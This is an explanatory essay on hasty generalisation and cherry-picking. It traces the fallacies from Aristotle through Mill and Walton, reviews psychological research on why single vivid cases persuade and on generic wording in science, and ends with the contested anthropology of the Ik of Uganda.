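# Judging arguments from single cases: cherry-picking and hasty generalisation

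## What hasty generalisation and cherry-picking are

Hasty generalisation and cherry-picking are two faults in arguments that rest a general claim on particular cases. A person generalises hastily by drawing a conclusion about a whole class from cases too few or too untypical to support it. A person cherry-picks by presenting cases because they fit a conclusion and leaving out others, already known or easy to find, that do not. Logicians count both as fallacies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* uses the working definition "an argument that seems to be better than it really is". For example, an argument about human nature from one striking event can seem very good.

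Suppose a lorry overturns on a ring road and spills its load of whisky. Within ten minutes, passing motorists are packing bottles into their boots while the driver sits in the cab with a broken wrist. A man who saw it tells the story at dinner and concludes, "That's people for you. They help themselves first."

The crash is the *case*, one event, group, person or experiment that somebody offers as evidence for a wider claim. The *class of cases* is everything the wider claim is about. Here that is presumably every time strangers come upon someone in trouble, though the man has not said so and might mean only the times when there is free whisky. The *claim* is that people put themselves first. It is generic, without a stated proportion or conditions, so it is hard to say how many helpful strangers would refute it.

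### Samples and soup

Statisticians call the class the *population* and the examined cases the *sample*. The Fallacy Files entry *Hasty Generalization* gives the example of a cook who sprinkles spices on a pot of soup, forgets to stir, and tastes a spoonful from the top. The spoonful is much spicier than the rest of the pot, so the cook wrongly decides that the soup is ready. A sample is *representative* when it resembles the population in the property at issue, and this spoonful does not resemble the whole pot in spiciness.

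Suppose the pot holds a hundred spoonfuls and the spice has reached only the top ten. The *base rate* of spicy spoonfuls, meaning how often the property occurs across the whole class, is then ten in a hundred. A cook who tastes five spoonfuls from the top finds all five spicy and becomes more confident that the whole pot is spicy, which is false, and further tasting from the top won't correct the mistake. Stirring the soup first would. Well-stirred soup is a *uniform class*, meaning its members hardly differ in the property at issue, so one spoonful is enough to judge the pot. Crowds at road accidents surely differ from one another more than spoonfuls of stirred soup do, so one crowd is weaker evidence about the rest.

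### Two separate faults

Hasty generalisation means drawing a broader conclusion than the cases shown can support, while cherry-picking means choosing which cases to show because they favour the conclusion. Either can occur without the other.

A woman moves into a block of forty flats. The first neighbour she meets carries a wardrobe up three flights for her, and she tells her friends that everyone in the building is kind. Her only mistake is generalising from one household to forty. She hasn't hidden any evidence, since this neighbour is the only one she has met. Lander University's *Converse Accident*, a teaching page for logic students, lists three ways such a generalisation can go wrong: the examples may be too few, untypical, or of a different kind from the things the conclusion is about.

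Suppose a clinic has treated two hundred people for a bad shoulder, and 180 recovered. The manager chooses sixty of the recoveries to publish in a leaflet, leaves out all twenty failures, and concludes that most patients recover. This is cherry-picking but not hasty generalisation. Sixty cases are plenty to support "most", the patients shown are typical of the clinic, and the conclusion is true. But readers can learn almost nothing from the leaflet about the chances of recovery, because the manager could have published the same sixty stories if only those sixty patients had recovered.

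The man at dinner may have both faults. Suppose he has come upon ten accidents in his life, and strangers stopped to help at nine of them. If he tells only the whisky story and concludes that people help themselves first, he has left out nine cases that do not fit and generalised from one untypical case to the whole class. He need not be dishonest. The *selection rule*, the procedure by which a case came to be shown, may simply be that he tells the story he remembers best, and ordinary help is easier to forget.

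John Stuart Mill distinguished the two faults in *A System of Logic* (1843). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used "non-observation" for overlooking contrary evidence, as when farmers keep trusting the weather forecasts in almanacs despite a long history of failures. He classed mistakes in generalising separately.

A cherry-picker breaks the requirement of total evidence, under which a person who reasons from cases must take account of all the available ones. Fallacy Files' *One-Sidedness* illustrates this with swans. Someone who has seen several white swans and one black one may conclude that most swans are white, or that swans typically are, but can reach "all swans are white" only by leaving out the black one. The entry also gives a real example that involves no generalisation. In a 2002 interview with *Time*, the former weapons inspector Scott Ritter declined to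 describe a children's prison that his team had inspected in Iraq. He said that what he saw was so horrible that people who wanted a war could use it, and that he was "waging peace". He held back a case that told against his side, though he let readers know he was doing so.

### From Aristotle to the small sample

The fallacy that textbooks now call hasty generalisation developed from a different mistake, which Aristotle described in *On Sophistical Refutations*. The mistake is to take what holds in a certain respect as though it held without qualification, and its Latin name is *secundum quid*, "in a certain respect". For example, a spruce has green foliage, but it would be wrong to conclude that the whole tree is green, since its trunk is brown. *Secundum Quid and the Pragmatics of Arguments* (Macagno, 2022) quotes another example from Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, the argument that Paris was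 justified in taking Helen because her father had left her free to choose. Her father's permission covered only her first choice of husband, so the argument fails because it drops a qualification of time, not because it relies on too small a sample.

The medieval logician John Buridan gave an example closer to the modern sense: wine is not good for someone with a fever, therefore wine is not good. The argument goes from some people to people in general, but its fault is still that the conclusion leaves out a qualification.

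Faulty induction, the drawing of a general conclusion from too few instances, has a separate history as a fallacy. Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole included it in their *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, and Isaac Watts called it "false induction" in his *Logick* of 1724. Modern textbooks merged it with *secundum quid*. Macagno traces the merger to Mill, who treated *secundum quid* as the loss of a condition from a general maxim. Mill's example was the maxim that money makes a person rich, which holds only if the person is free to spend it. Economists who forgot the condition concluded that a country should draw money in and keep it there. H. W. B. Joseph followed Mill in 1906, and so did Irving Copi, whose *Introduction to Logic* became a standard textbook. Copi called the fallacy "converse accident", and later editions call it "hasty generalization".

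So one name now covers two errors. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher of argument, separates them in a passage reprinted in the quotation collection *Hasty Generalization and Secundum Quid*. One is a statistical error in generalising from a sample to a wider population. The other is ignoring qualifications to a *defeasible* generalisation, one that normally holds but has exceptions. Walton had earlier classed the second error as a type of the first, as the title of his article *Ignoring qualifications (secundum quid) as a subfallacy of hasty generalization* (1990) shows.

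The difference matters because adding more cases, fairly chosen, will repair a bad sample but will not restore a qualification that the conclusion has left out. A thousand spilled loads of whisky would show what people do when there is whisky to take and no policeman in sight, but not what they do when there is only a man with a broken wrist.

Palomar College's *Hasty Generalization*, a teaching text on the error of generalising from too small a sample, also makes the error of dropping a qualification. It states that no "reasonably diverse" population is so small that one or two members make a sufficient sample, then concludes that any inductive argument from one or two instances commits the fallacy. The conclusion omits "reasonably diverse", so it wrongly covers uniform populations such as a pot of stirred soup, where one spoonful is a sufficient sample.

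Walton also offers a scale for seeing how far an arguer has jumped. He describes hasty generalisation as pushing the reasoning forward from one of five levels to another. Here they are with the whisky story filled in:

| Walton's level | The claim | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Example | At this crash, strangers took the bottles | The facts of the crash |
| Particular claim | Some strangers take what they can | One instance proves it |
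| Plausible generalisation | Typically, strangers take what they can | Exceptions do not refute it |
| Inductive generalisation | Most strangers take what they can | A count |
| Universal generalisation | All strangers take what they can | One honest stranger refutes it |

The crash supports a claim only about "some strangers". When the man at dinner says "That's people for you", he makes one of the broader claims lower in the table, but he has not said which.

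### Why both are informal fallacies

A reader can detect a formal fallacy from an argument's logical form alone. For example, someone who knows nothing about roads can spot the fault in "If it rained, the road is wet; it did not rain; so the road is not wet." Readers usually cannot detect an informal fallacy this way because it depends on the content of the reasoning and possibly on its purpose, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on fallacies.

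Whether a generalisation is hasty can depend on facts outside the argument. "This spoonful is salty, so the soup is salty" and "this crowd stole, so crowds steal" have the same form, and both premises may be true. Neither conclusion follows with certainty. The first argument is good and the second poor because somebody stirred the soup, which makes one spoonful likely to taste like the rest.

Cherry-picking is even harder to see, because the fault lies in what the speaker left out. In *Jumping to a Conclusion*, Walton and Gordon separate overlooked or suppressed evidence from two other errors, insufficient evidence and a refusal to allow exceptions, and class all three as jumping to a conclusion. They also show that an argument from missing information can be reasonable. A passenger who finds no flight from Vancouver to New York on the departures board can reasonably conclude that there is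 none, because airports list all their flights. A listener who hears six cases for a claim and none against it is likely to reason the same way, assuming that somebody would have mentioned any contrary cases. The reliability of that inference depends on how thoroughly the speaker searched and how honestly they reported what they found.

Whether selecting evidence is a fallacy also depends on the purpose of the argument. A defence lawyer presents only the evidence that favours the client, and Fallacy Files does not count this as a fallacy, because the prosecutor will present the rest and the jury will hear both sides. The same selection in a scholarly article would be a serious fault, since its readers have a right to expect the author to present all the evidence.

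### Hamblin's difficulty and Woods's answer

Charles Hamblin, whose book *Fallacies* (1970) revived academic work on the subject, called the usual textbook account of fallacies "as debased, worn-out and dogmatic a treatment as could be imagined". He had particular difficulty with hasty generalisation, because nobody can examine every member of a class such as "people", so any general claim about people goes from part to whole. Arnauld and Nicole had warned that inductions from fewer than all instances often lead to error, and David Hume, as Hamblin reads him, held that every argument from particular cases to a general rule must be fallacious. By that test, even the induction that sea water is salty, Arnauld and Nicole's own example, is a fallacy.

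Žagar (2021), in *Four Critical Essays on Argumentation*, quotes Hamblin's conclusion that *secundum quid* is "an ever-present and unavoidable possibility in practical situations". Žagar, who has hasty generalisation in mind here, thinks this raises the question of whether it is a fallacy at all. That seems to go further than Hamblin's sentence, because the possibility of an error can be unavoidable even when the error itself is avoidable. But it does follow that "you have generalised from a part to the whole" is not a criticism by itself, because everybody does this.

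*Fallacies as Cognitive Virtues* (Gabbay and Woods, 2009) defends people who generalise quickly. It argues that whether reasoning is fallacious depends on the reasoner's aim and the standard of proof that aim requires. Individuals have little time and information, so they sensibly set themselves modest aims, for which their hasty generalisations are "cheap, irresistible and typically accurate enough". Most of these generalisations are also generic, so one exception does not refute them. By contrast, NASA's engineers needed scientific certainty when they generalised about the O-rings that seal a rocket's joints, and haste would have been catastrophic. Before accusing anyone of the fallacy, a critic therefore needs independent reasons to think that the reasoner's aim called for the stricter standard.

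This is a good account of what the accusation requires. The evidence that quick generalisations are mostly right is weaker. Gabbay and Woods point out that human beings survive, prosper and occasionally build great civilisations, which is a long way from a tally of generalisations that came out true. They also rely on individuals getting quick feedback and correcting themselves in time. That is plausible for someone who runs from an animal with large fangs, where a false alarm costs only a little breath. Beliefs about human nature get much less correction. A man who is sure that strangers only help themselves may never ask one for help, and so never find out. (Gabbay and Woods defend several of the eighteen standard textbook fallacies as virtues, test the idea here on just one, and cheerfully admit that the sample is small.)

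In *Hasty Generalization* (2000), John Woods discusses a remark in *The New Rhetoric*, by Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, that a particular case "makes generalization possible". Woods denies that the remark endorses hasty generalisation, although it appears to. It need not, because a case may suggest a generalisation, or properly support one if it is representative of its class, even though many other cases do neither.

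It is therefore easy to apply the label too soon. Žagar criticises the linguist Ruth Wodak for calling some people's presentations of themselves hasty generalisations. He objects that she would first have to show that anybody meant those self-descriptions to hold for others. The dinner guest might also have been telling a story to illustrate something he already had good evidence for.

Before calling an argument a hasty generalisation or cherry-picking, a reader has to examine that particular argument. The reader needs to know what the speaker wants the case to prove, since a claim about "some people" needs far less evidence than one about "most people". They also need to check whether the event happened as the speaker tells it, how this case came to be used rather than another, and how much the members of the class differ. Then they need to collect the other cases and count them.

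## Why one vivid case persuades

Few people at a dinner table make those checks, and many would take the man's word about people in general. Psychologists have studied why since the early 1970s. They have found that the problem goes beyond haste, because a listener may generalise from a case even when they know it is untypical.

### The welfare recipient and the prison guard

In 1980, Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett reported an experiment in which participants read a story about one woman on welfare, the American system of payments to poor households. Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, a textbook summary, describes her as someone who abused the system. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, a web page on the research, the researchers told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told a control group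 nothing about how typical she was. The story lowered readers' opinion of welfare whether they had heard that she was typical or atypical.

Readers who accept that the woman is unlike most recipients should learn almost nothing about the others from her. These readers were told she was atypical and still judged the others by her.

In a second study, participants watched a videotaped interview with a man whom the researchers introduced as a prison guard. He was humane in one version and callous in another. Viewers of the humane guard thought better of prison guards in general than viewers of the callous one, and again it hardly mattered whether the researchers had called the man typical. Prejudice against the group might have explained the result of the welfare study, but it would not lead people to think well of guards after seeing a kind one.

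A small shift in a reader's opinion could be reasonable, because the story is evidence that people sometimes abuse welfare, and somebody who had never thought of that might like the system less, however rare the abuse. But readers who believed the woman was typical should then have shifted much further, because for them she represented most people on welfare. In fact, labelling her typical or atypical made little difference to how far readers shifted.

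### The law of small numbers

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had already found that people pay too little attention to how many cases they have. Under the *law of large numbers*, a theorem of probability, a larger random sample is likely to come closer to the make-up of the population. Suppose an urn holds 70% blue gumballs and 30% red. An estimate of the share of blue based on a single gumball is off by 42 percentage points on average. With a sample of four, the average error is about 19 points, and with 25 it is about 7.

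Tversky and Kahneman found that people, including trained researchers, expect a small sample to match its population nearly as well as a large one would. In 1971 they jokingly named this mistaken belief the *law of small numbers*.

One of their problems concerns a town with two hospitals. About 45 babies are born each day in the larger hospital and about 15 in the smaller. Roughly half of all babies are boys, but the share varies from day to day. For a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of its babies were boys. Which hospital records more such days? Of 95 undergraduates, 53 answered that the two would record about the same number, and the rest split evenly between the hospitals.

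The smaller hospital records more than twice as many days when over 60% of the babies born are boys. With 15 births a day, that means at least ten boys, which happens on about 15% of days, or 55 days a year. With 45 births a day, the larger hospital must have at least 28 boys, which happens on about 7% of days, or 25 days a year.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge how probable a sample is by how closely it resembles the population and the process that produced it. A day with 60% boys looks just as much like "about half boys" in one hospital as in the other, so people think it equally likely in both. They ignore the number of babies because it doesn't affect the resemblance. A listener who asks whether the whisky crowd looks like people as he knows them makes the same mistake. If he already suspects that people are selfish, one crowd fits that view as well as fifty would,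 and he doesn't notice that he hasn't seen the other forty-nine.

People sometimes take sample size into account. In a 1983 study by Nisbett and others, they were warier of generalising from a single instance when they thought the class was varied.

### Stopping too early

A bad first sample does little harm to a person who keeps looking. *Learning Too Much From Too Little* (Bai, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2025) used six experiments with 1,565 participants to test whether people do keep looking.

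In the first experiment, 120 students learned about a group of strangers from computer-generated faces. They saw eleven faces one at a time, each with the share of money the person had given away, and the people with narrower faces had given more. Another 110 faces were available, and across the whole set, face shape was unrelated to giving. The researchers made about half of the students look at every face and let the others stop when they liked, after a warning in bold type that decisions based on small samples are not always accurate. Students who were free to stop looked at 23 of the 121 faces on average. When they decided how much money to entrust to members of the group, they relied more on the false link than the students who had seen every face.

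The researchers had told these students that the eleven faces were a random selection, but had in fact picked them to show a perfect pattern. Eleven unrelated gifts would fall in exactly that order by chance about once in forty million tries, so anyone who believed the instructions had good reason to believe in the link.

The fourth experiment removed most of this excuse. The researchers showed only three faces, in random order, no longer described them as random, and paid five cents for each accurate guess. Three faces with different widths and different gifts will fall into perfect rising or falling order by chance one time in three. Participants still picked up the pattern, looked at an average of ten of the remaining 22 faces, and then applied the pattern to strangers.

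The results differed in the fifth experiment, where each person's first three faces really were drawn at random. The patterns in those faces were weaker, and participants' final guesses did not follow them. The guesses instead followed the pattern each person found in the sample they went on to collect, about 13 faces out of 25. So first cases do not always fix an impression, though people still stopped while their sample was small enough to mislead them.

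Whether participants stopped too early depends on what their time was worth. Bai and colleagues simulated a learner that is penalised for each extra face it looks at. At some penalties, the best policy was to look at nine more faces, the average for participants in the third experiment. This fits Gabbay and Woods's defence of quick generalisation, which holds that stopping can be sensible for the person who stops even if it leaves them with a false belief. But the simulation includes only the learner's own losses, and a false belief about what people with a certain kind of face are like also harms those people.

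In the last experiment, participants could pay two cents before each guess to learn what the person had donated last time, which perfectly predicted the answer. Buying the hint every time would have earned them about 90 cents, compared with 15 cents for guessing at random. Two thirds of the participants bought it fewer than ten times in thirty. Those who bought it more than twenty times mostly ignored the faces, though they may have been more careful people to begin with.

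The participants saw nothing more vivid than a computer-generated face and a sum of money, so a case can mislead without being gripping.

### Stories against statistics

Suppose another guest answers the whisky story with the statistic that strangers stop to help at nine out of ten accidents.

In *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (2020), Traci Freling and colleagues pooled experiments comparing anecdotes with statistics. Statistics were more persuasive when people were not emotionally involved, while anecdotes were more persuasive when they were, for example when the message concerned a severe threat or their own health. Anecdotes probably also have the advantage in arguments about murder and cruelty.

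A story's effect on belief also fades more slowly than a statistic's. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), the economists Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann gave people either a statistic or a story about the same sort of question and measured their beliefs immediately and a day later. The effect of a statistic shrank by 73%, and the effect of a story by 32%. Suppose the guest's figure moves a listener by twenty points and the whisky story moves her by ten the other way. At those rates, about five points of the figure's effect and seven of the story's remain by the next evening, so she has gone from rightly favouring the figure at dinner to favouring the story, without hearing anything new.

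Memory also tends to supply atypical cases. *The least likely of times* (2005) reports three studies in which some participants were asked to recall any instance of an event and others an atypical one. Both groups recalled equally atypical instances, but only those asked for any instance made extreme forecasts of how they would feel about such events in future. They assumed the instance they recalled was typical, while the others knew they had chosen an unusual one.

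Knowing that a case was untypical helped here, but not for Hamill's readers. The studies differ in several ways, and it is hard to say which difference matters. Perhaps a person who searches her own memory for an odd case also has ordinary ones to compare it with, while Hamill's readers may have had only the woman in the story in mind.

### Does vividness matter?

The usual explanation is that a single case persuades because it is vivid. Nisbett and Lee Ross called information vivid when it is likely to hold attention and excite the imagination because it is emotionally interesting, concrete, and close to the listener in time, place or the senses. An overturned lorry is vivid in this sense, unlike a figure such as "nine in ten".

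The evidence for this explanation was poor for a long time. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory work in 1982 and judged the effect "weak if existent at all" (reported in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, agreed that vividness often makes no difference to attitudes, and added that it can shift them in either direction. In one experiment, people who heard a recorded editorial in concrete language agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version. The experimenters thought the vivid detail had distracted people from the argument.

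Another pair of experiments suggests how vividness may have got its reputation for persuading people. People rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but the messages did not change more minds. Anyone who relies on an impression of what persuades an audience, such as a speaker or advertiser, could easily make the same mistake.

Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than pallid ones, and stated intentions by 0.39. If attitudes are normally distributed, someone who saw the vivid version would have a more favourable attitude than someone who saw the pallid one about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if vividness made no difference.

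Even that estimate is probably too high. Blondé and Girandola left out studies that reported a non-significant result without the averages needed to calculate an effect, which excludes small effects more often than large ones. When an experiment had several degrees of vividness, they compared only the most and least vivid versions. Taylor and Thompson's "weak" therefore looks about right, but their "if existent at all" looks too sceptical.

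The dispute doesn't undermine Hamill's result, because Hamill and colleagues did not compare a vivid case with a dull one. Everyone who read the woman's story read about the same woman, and the surprise was that telling them how typical she was made so little difference. The same might have happened with a flat case report. Still, Hamill's two studies came from one team and are weak evidence of how much people in general neglect typicality.

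### What training changes

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tried to teach people to notice sample size. Their first experiment had 347 participants, adults and high school students from New Jersey suburbs. One group read a four-page explanation of the law of large numbers and watched an experimenter draw samples of one, four and 25 gumballs from an urn. A second group read three everyday problems with worked answers, and a third had both lessons. A fourth had only a one-sentence statement of the law with a brief example, and a control group received no training. All participants then gave written answers to 18 problems, and the law was relevant to 15 of them. In one problem, a high school senior had to choose between two colleges based on his own and his friends' reactions to them.

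| Preparation | Answers that used statistical reasoning | Share of those that used it well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence reminder | 44% | 58% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Explanation and gumballs | 56% | 67% |
| Both lessons | 64% | 71% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all answers that were both statistical and good. That share rose from about 23% with no preparation to about 46% with both lessons, which took twenty-five minutes in total. The reminder had almost no effect, which suggests that a motto is unlikely to cure hasty generalisation.

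Participants reasoned statistically on 75% of problems with an obvious element of chance, such as slot machines, but on only 33% of those that depended on personal impressions. Training helped about equally with both. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, this pattern was the same whether the worked examples were about chance events, measurable things such as sports results, or personal impressions. For example, people who had practised on lotteries also got better at judging colleges.

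Training might instead have taught people to complain about small samples whether or not the complaint was justified. On four of the seven problems where it was unjustified, trained people made it no more often than untrained people. On the other three, about 16% of trained people made it, compared with about 10% of untrained people.

The tests in these experiments came straight after the lesson, so Fong and colleagues also looked for an effect outside the laboratory. They telephoned 193 men on an introductory statistics course, half in the first week of term and half in the last, and pretended to be surveying opinions on sport. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that performance varies and the award goes to somebody who has just had an exceptional year, so his next is likely to be good but not as good. The share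 of statistical answers rose from 16% to 37% over the term. On a question about early-season batting averages it rose from 50% to 70%, and on two other questions the course had no effect.

Fong and colleagues chose problems that some untrained people already answer statistically. They deliberately avoided problems that almost nobody answers that way, and named Hamill's study as an example. Their results therefore don't show whether a short course would protect a reader of the welfare story. The gumball lesson also concerns random samples, which come closer to the population only as they get larger. A trained listener may object that the whisky story is only one crash, and then be satisfied by six more that the man has picked in the same way.

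The third experiment asked participants why a travelling businesswoman who has a superb first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed when she goes back. Only 5% of students who had not studied statistics gave a statistical explanation, such as that she had been lucky the first time. Among research staff, nearly all of them scientists with doctorates, 80% did, though they may also have been more intelligent or eaten out more often. Other participants read a version in which a businessman in Japan cannot read the menu, so he drops a pencil on it and orders the dish nearest to where it lands. Half of the untrained students who read this version gave a statistical explanation.

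The pencil makes it clear that the first dinner was one of many the kitchen might have served. Listeners can do something similar by picturing the crash as one slip of paper from a box that holds every accident at which strangers were present, and wondering what is on the other slips. This prompts them to think about chance, but they still need to know how. Only one in ten of the statistical answers that untrained students gave to the restaurant problem was good.

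## Deciding what the case is supposed to prove

The whisky crash proves some claims outright and has almost no bearing on others. The table lists the claims that people want such stories to support, roughly from weakest to strongest. Here, a sound case means one that happened as the speaker tells it.

| Claim | In the whisky story | What one sound case does for it |
|---|---|---|
| It can happen | Strangers can loot a lorry while its driver sits hurt | Proves it |
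| It does not always happen otherwise | Strangers do not always put the injured first | Proves it |
| It usually happens | At most accidents, strangers help themselves first | Rules out "never", and little more |
| This factor causes it | Free drink makes strangers ignore an injured man | Leaves open what they would have done without the drink |
| People are like this | Human beings put themselves first | Leaves open what people do in other conditions |

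One case is enough to show that something can happen, because whatever has happened is possible. It is also enough to show that something isn't always true, because a single exception refutes a claim that it is. But proving these claims is useful only if somebody doubts them, and hardly anyone at the dinner table believes that strangers never steal. The man's story proves something the guests already knew, which may be why he goes on to claim more.

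"Usually" is a claim about what share of cases turn out a certain way, and one crash shows only that the share is above zero. The man would need to count the outcomes in a fairly chosen set of cases.

A causal claim needs a comparison. To show that the free whisky made people ignore the driver, the man would have to know what a similar crowd does when the lorry is carrying gravel. Walton's five levels sort claims mainly by how much of the class they cover, and there is no separate level for causal claims.

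"People are like this" is the hardest claim to pin down, because it covers many conditions and the speaker seldom names them. It also competes with the causal claim. "Look what free drink does to people" and "That's people for you" sound like the same remark, but the more the whisky explains the looting, the weaker the crash is as evidence of how people behave where there is no whisky.

### Clausewitz on examples from war

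The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz drew similar distinctions in *On War*, written in the early nineteenth century. He objected to military writers who scattered battles through their books as proof, and he listed four uses of a historical example. Two of these are to explain an idea and to show how it works out among the small circumstances that a general statement leaves out. He thought historical accuracy was secondary for these two uses, and that an invented case might serve as well.

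A writer may also use an example to prove that something is possible, and one undoubted fact is usually enough for this. Anyone who claims that a fortified position can serve its purpose under certain conditions need only mention Bunzelwitz, where Frederick the Great entrenched his army in 1761.

The remaining use is to prove a general truth, which Clausewitz thought much harder. A writer who wants to show that cavalry should stand behind the infantry and not in line with it has to trace how the cavalry's position contributed to the result in each battle. Naming some defeats with the cavalry on the flanks and some victories with it behind isn't enough. If he lacks the detail, he can partly make up for it with more battles, because the circumstances he leaves out may cancel one another. Clausewitz called this "a very dangerous method". If somebody lists a dozen battles lost by armies that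 attacked in separate converging columns, an opponent can list a dozen won the same way, and neither has proved anything. He preferred one example analysed thoroughly to ten touched on lightly.

He also saw that a case told briefly will fit opposite theories. Some writers cited the Austrian commander Daun's campaigns as models of prudence, others as examples of timidity. Napoleon's defeat in 1812 could illustrate too much energy or too little.

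Close analysis of one battle can show why one side lost, which no list of results can do, but it can't show by itself that other battles are similar. Clausewitz partly addressed this problem by recommending examples from the wars since the 1740s, in which armies carried much the same weapons as in his own day. He thought ancient battles were nearly useless for questions of detail.

### How generic wording moves a claim up the ladder

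Speakers rarely say when they have moved from claiming that something can happen to claiming that it usually does, and generic wording makes the shift easy to miss. The developmental psychologist Maureen Callanan, quoted by UC Santa Cruz (2019), contrasted "What the 5-year-olds in this study did" with "What 5-year-olds do". The second phrase extends the finding from the children observed to all five-year-olds, though Callanan pointed out that most research in the field has studied white, middle-class children.

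Generic claims spread more easily because people accept them on limited evidence but take them to apply to nearly every case. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, describe experiments by Andrei Cimpian and colleagues (2010) on invented creatures called lorches. Participants often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" as true when fewer than half of all lorches had them. But participants who were given the sentence and asked how many lorches had purple feathers put the share at over 90%. There was no such gap for "Most lorches have purple feathers".

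A claim can become stronger just by being repeated, without any new evidence. For example, someone who knows that 40% of lorches are purple honestly says that lorches are purple, and the listener concludes that more than 90% are, though neither has misused the sentence.

Callanan, Jasmine DeJesus and two other psychologists looked for generic wording in 1,149 articles that leading psychology journals published in 2015 and 2016. They reported in *Generic Language in Scientific Communication* (2019) that 89% of the articles made at least one generic claim about their results in the title, the abstract or the short list of highlights. DeJesus (2020), in *How scientists communicate*, gives a typical example, that women see high-level positions as less desirable than men do. Articles based on small samples were no less likely to use such wording than articles based on large ones, so a reader can't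 tell from the phrase "women see" how many women the researchers asked. Authors who described the racial background of their participants made generic claims less often than authors who did not.

DeJesus and colleagues showed 1,578 online participants and students research findings worded in different ways. People judged a finding more important when it described "people with dysphoria" (a persistent low mood) in general than when it described some people with dysphoria under certain circumstances. Researchers who want attention therefore have a reason to prefer the general wording.

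Small changes of wording may have little effect on how broadly readers interpret a claim. Clelland and Haigh showed 101 adults 18 real health headlines, such as "Exercise helps teens quit smoking", and altered some of them. Changing "helps teens" to "helps some teens" made readers rate the findings as slightly less important and less general. Changing "helps" to "helped" made no difference.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate how widely 18 findings from psychology and medicine applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Across all groups, the past tense lowered the ratings by about a third of a point, but much of that came from specialists. Psychologists rated generic claims 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and the gap widened to about 0.8 when the claims were in the past tense.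 So when a psychologist writes "helped" to mean only the people in the study, lay readers may take it to mean people in general. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have rated how broad the sentence sounded rather than how widely they believed the finding applied.

Two chatbots in the same study, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, rated the generic claims as even broader than laypeople did. This matters to people who read chatbot summaries of research, because earlier work by Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee found chatbots replacing qualified claims with generic ones.

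*Constraints on Generality (COG)* (Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, 2017) proposes that every empirical paper include a statement identifying the population to which its results are expected to apply, with reasons. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay wrote sample statements for their own past studies. In one of those studies, Lindsay and colleagues tried to get undergraduates to "remember" putting slime in a teacher's desk at the age of six or seven, which had never happened. A substantial share came to remember it, especially after seeing a class photograph. The sample statement warns readers not to use that share to predict how often people falsely remember childhood sexual abuse. The experiment shows that suggestion can produce false memories, but readers can't assume that it usually does so at the same rate.

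Some psychologists have taken up the idea. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology offers model statements in *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section*. *Diversity, Openness, and Generality in Practice*, an audit of 728 articles published in *Psychological Science* from 2019 to 2024, found that authors had become markedly more restrained in their conclusions, while the range of people and places they studied had hardly widened. Limiting a conclusion is easier than studying people in more places, but it does little for someone who reads only the headline.

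### The Ik of Uganda

Colin Turnbull's *The Mountain People* (1972) led many readers to draw a view of human nature from one case. Turnbull, an anthropologist, did fieldwork between 1964 and 1967 among the Ik, a small people in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda. He called them "the loveless people" and described, among other things, parents abandoning their children. He attributed this to a culture that had adapted to scarcity. He concluded from their case that the human values people most prize are not inherent in human beings, who can do without them. He recommended rounding the Ik up in groups of about ten, without regard to kinship, and resettling them too far away to return, so that their culture would disappear.

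*Time* and *The New York Times* reviewed the book, and the Royal Shakespeare Company performed a play based on it. The anthropologist Margaret Mead said the Ik had become "monstrous beyond belief". The biologist Richard Dawkins cited their "utter selfishness" to show how much human cultures differ.

Turnbull was living among the Ik during the drought and famine of 1965 and 1966. Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, note that several children and elders he knew died of the famine. The linguist Bernd Heine, who worked among the Ik for two months in 1983, found many errors in Turnbull's book. He wrote that he sometimes felt he was dealing with "an entirely different people".

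Cathryn Townsend did fieldwork there between 2016 and 2018 and saw households sharing food, water, beer and money. The Ik told her that people should share more in the dry season, when food is short. She also had 120 adults play the Dictator Game, in which each player received twenty coins, worth roughly a day's wage, and decided how many to give to an anonymous member of the community.

The thirty players who heard only the plain rules gave away 23.3% on average. In 17 comparable studies of other societies, the average was 35.4%. Other players heard that the recipient was in need, or first answered a question about the Earth spirits, which many Ik believe bring trouble to people who do not share. Neither prompt alone made a statistically significant difference, but players given both gave significantly more than those who heard only the plain rules. Across all four versions, the average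 gift was about 30%, although the most common gift was nothing.

Townsend and colleagues conclude that the Ik are on a par with people elsewhere, because the statistics from the 17 studies allowed the next society to fall anywhere between 18.9% and 51.9%. That range is wide, and the Ik's 23.3% is near the bottom of it. Thirty people who happened to be in the villages when Townsend visited cannot show that the Ik are as generous as everyone else. They do make it hard to maintain that the Ik lack generosity, and Townsend's observations of daily life, which the game leaves out, also count against that claim.

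Turnbull's case strongly supports the weakest claims on the ladder. Townsend and colleagues allow that his observations may have been accurate. If they were, they prove that a community can stop sharing and that parents do not always look after their children. Nothing the Ik do now could change either conclusion. Showing that starving communities usually behave this way would require a collection of them, and Turnbull had only one.

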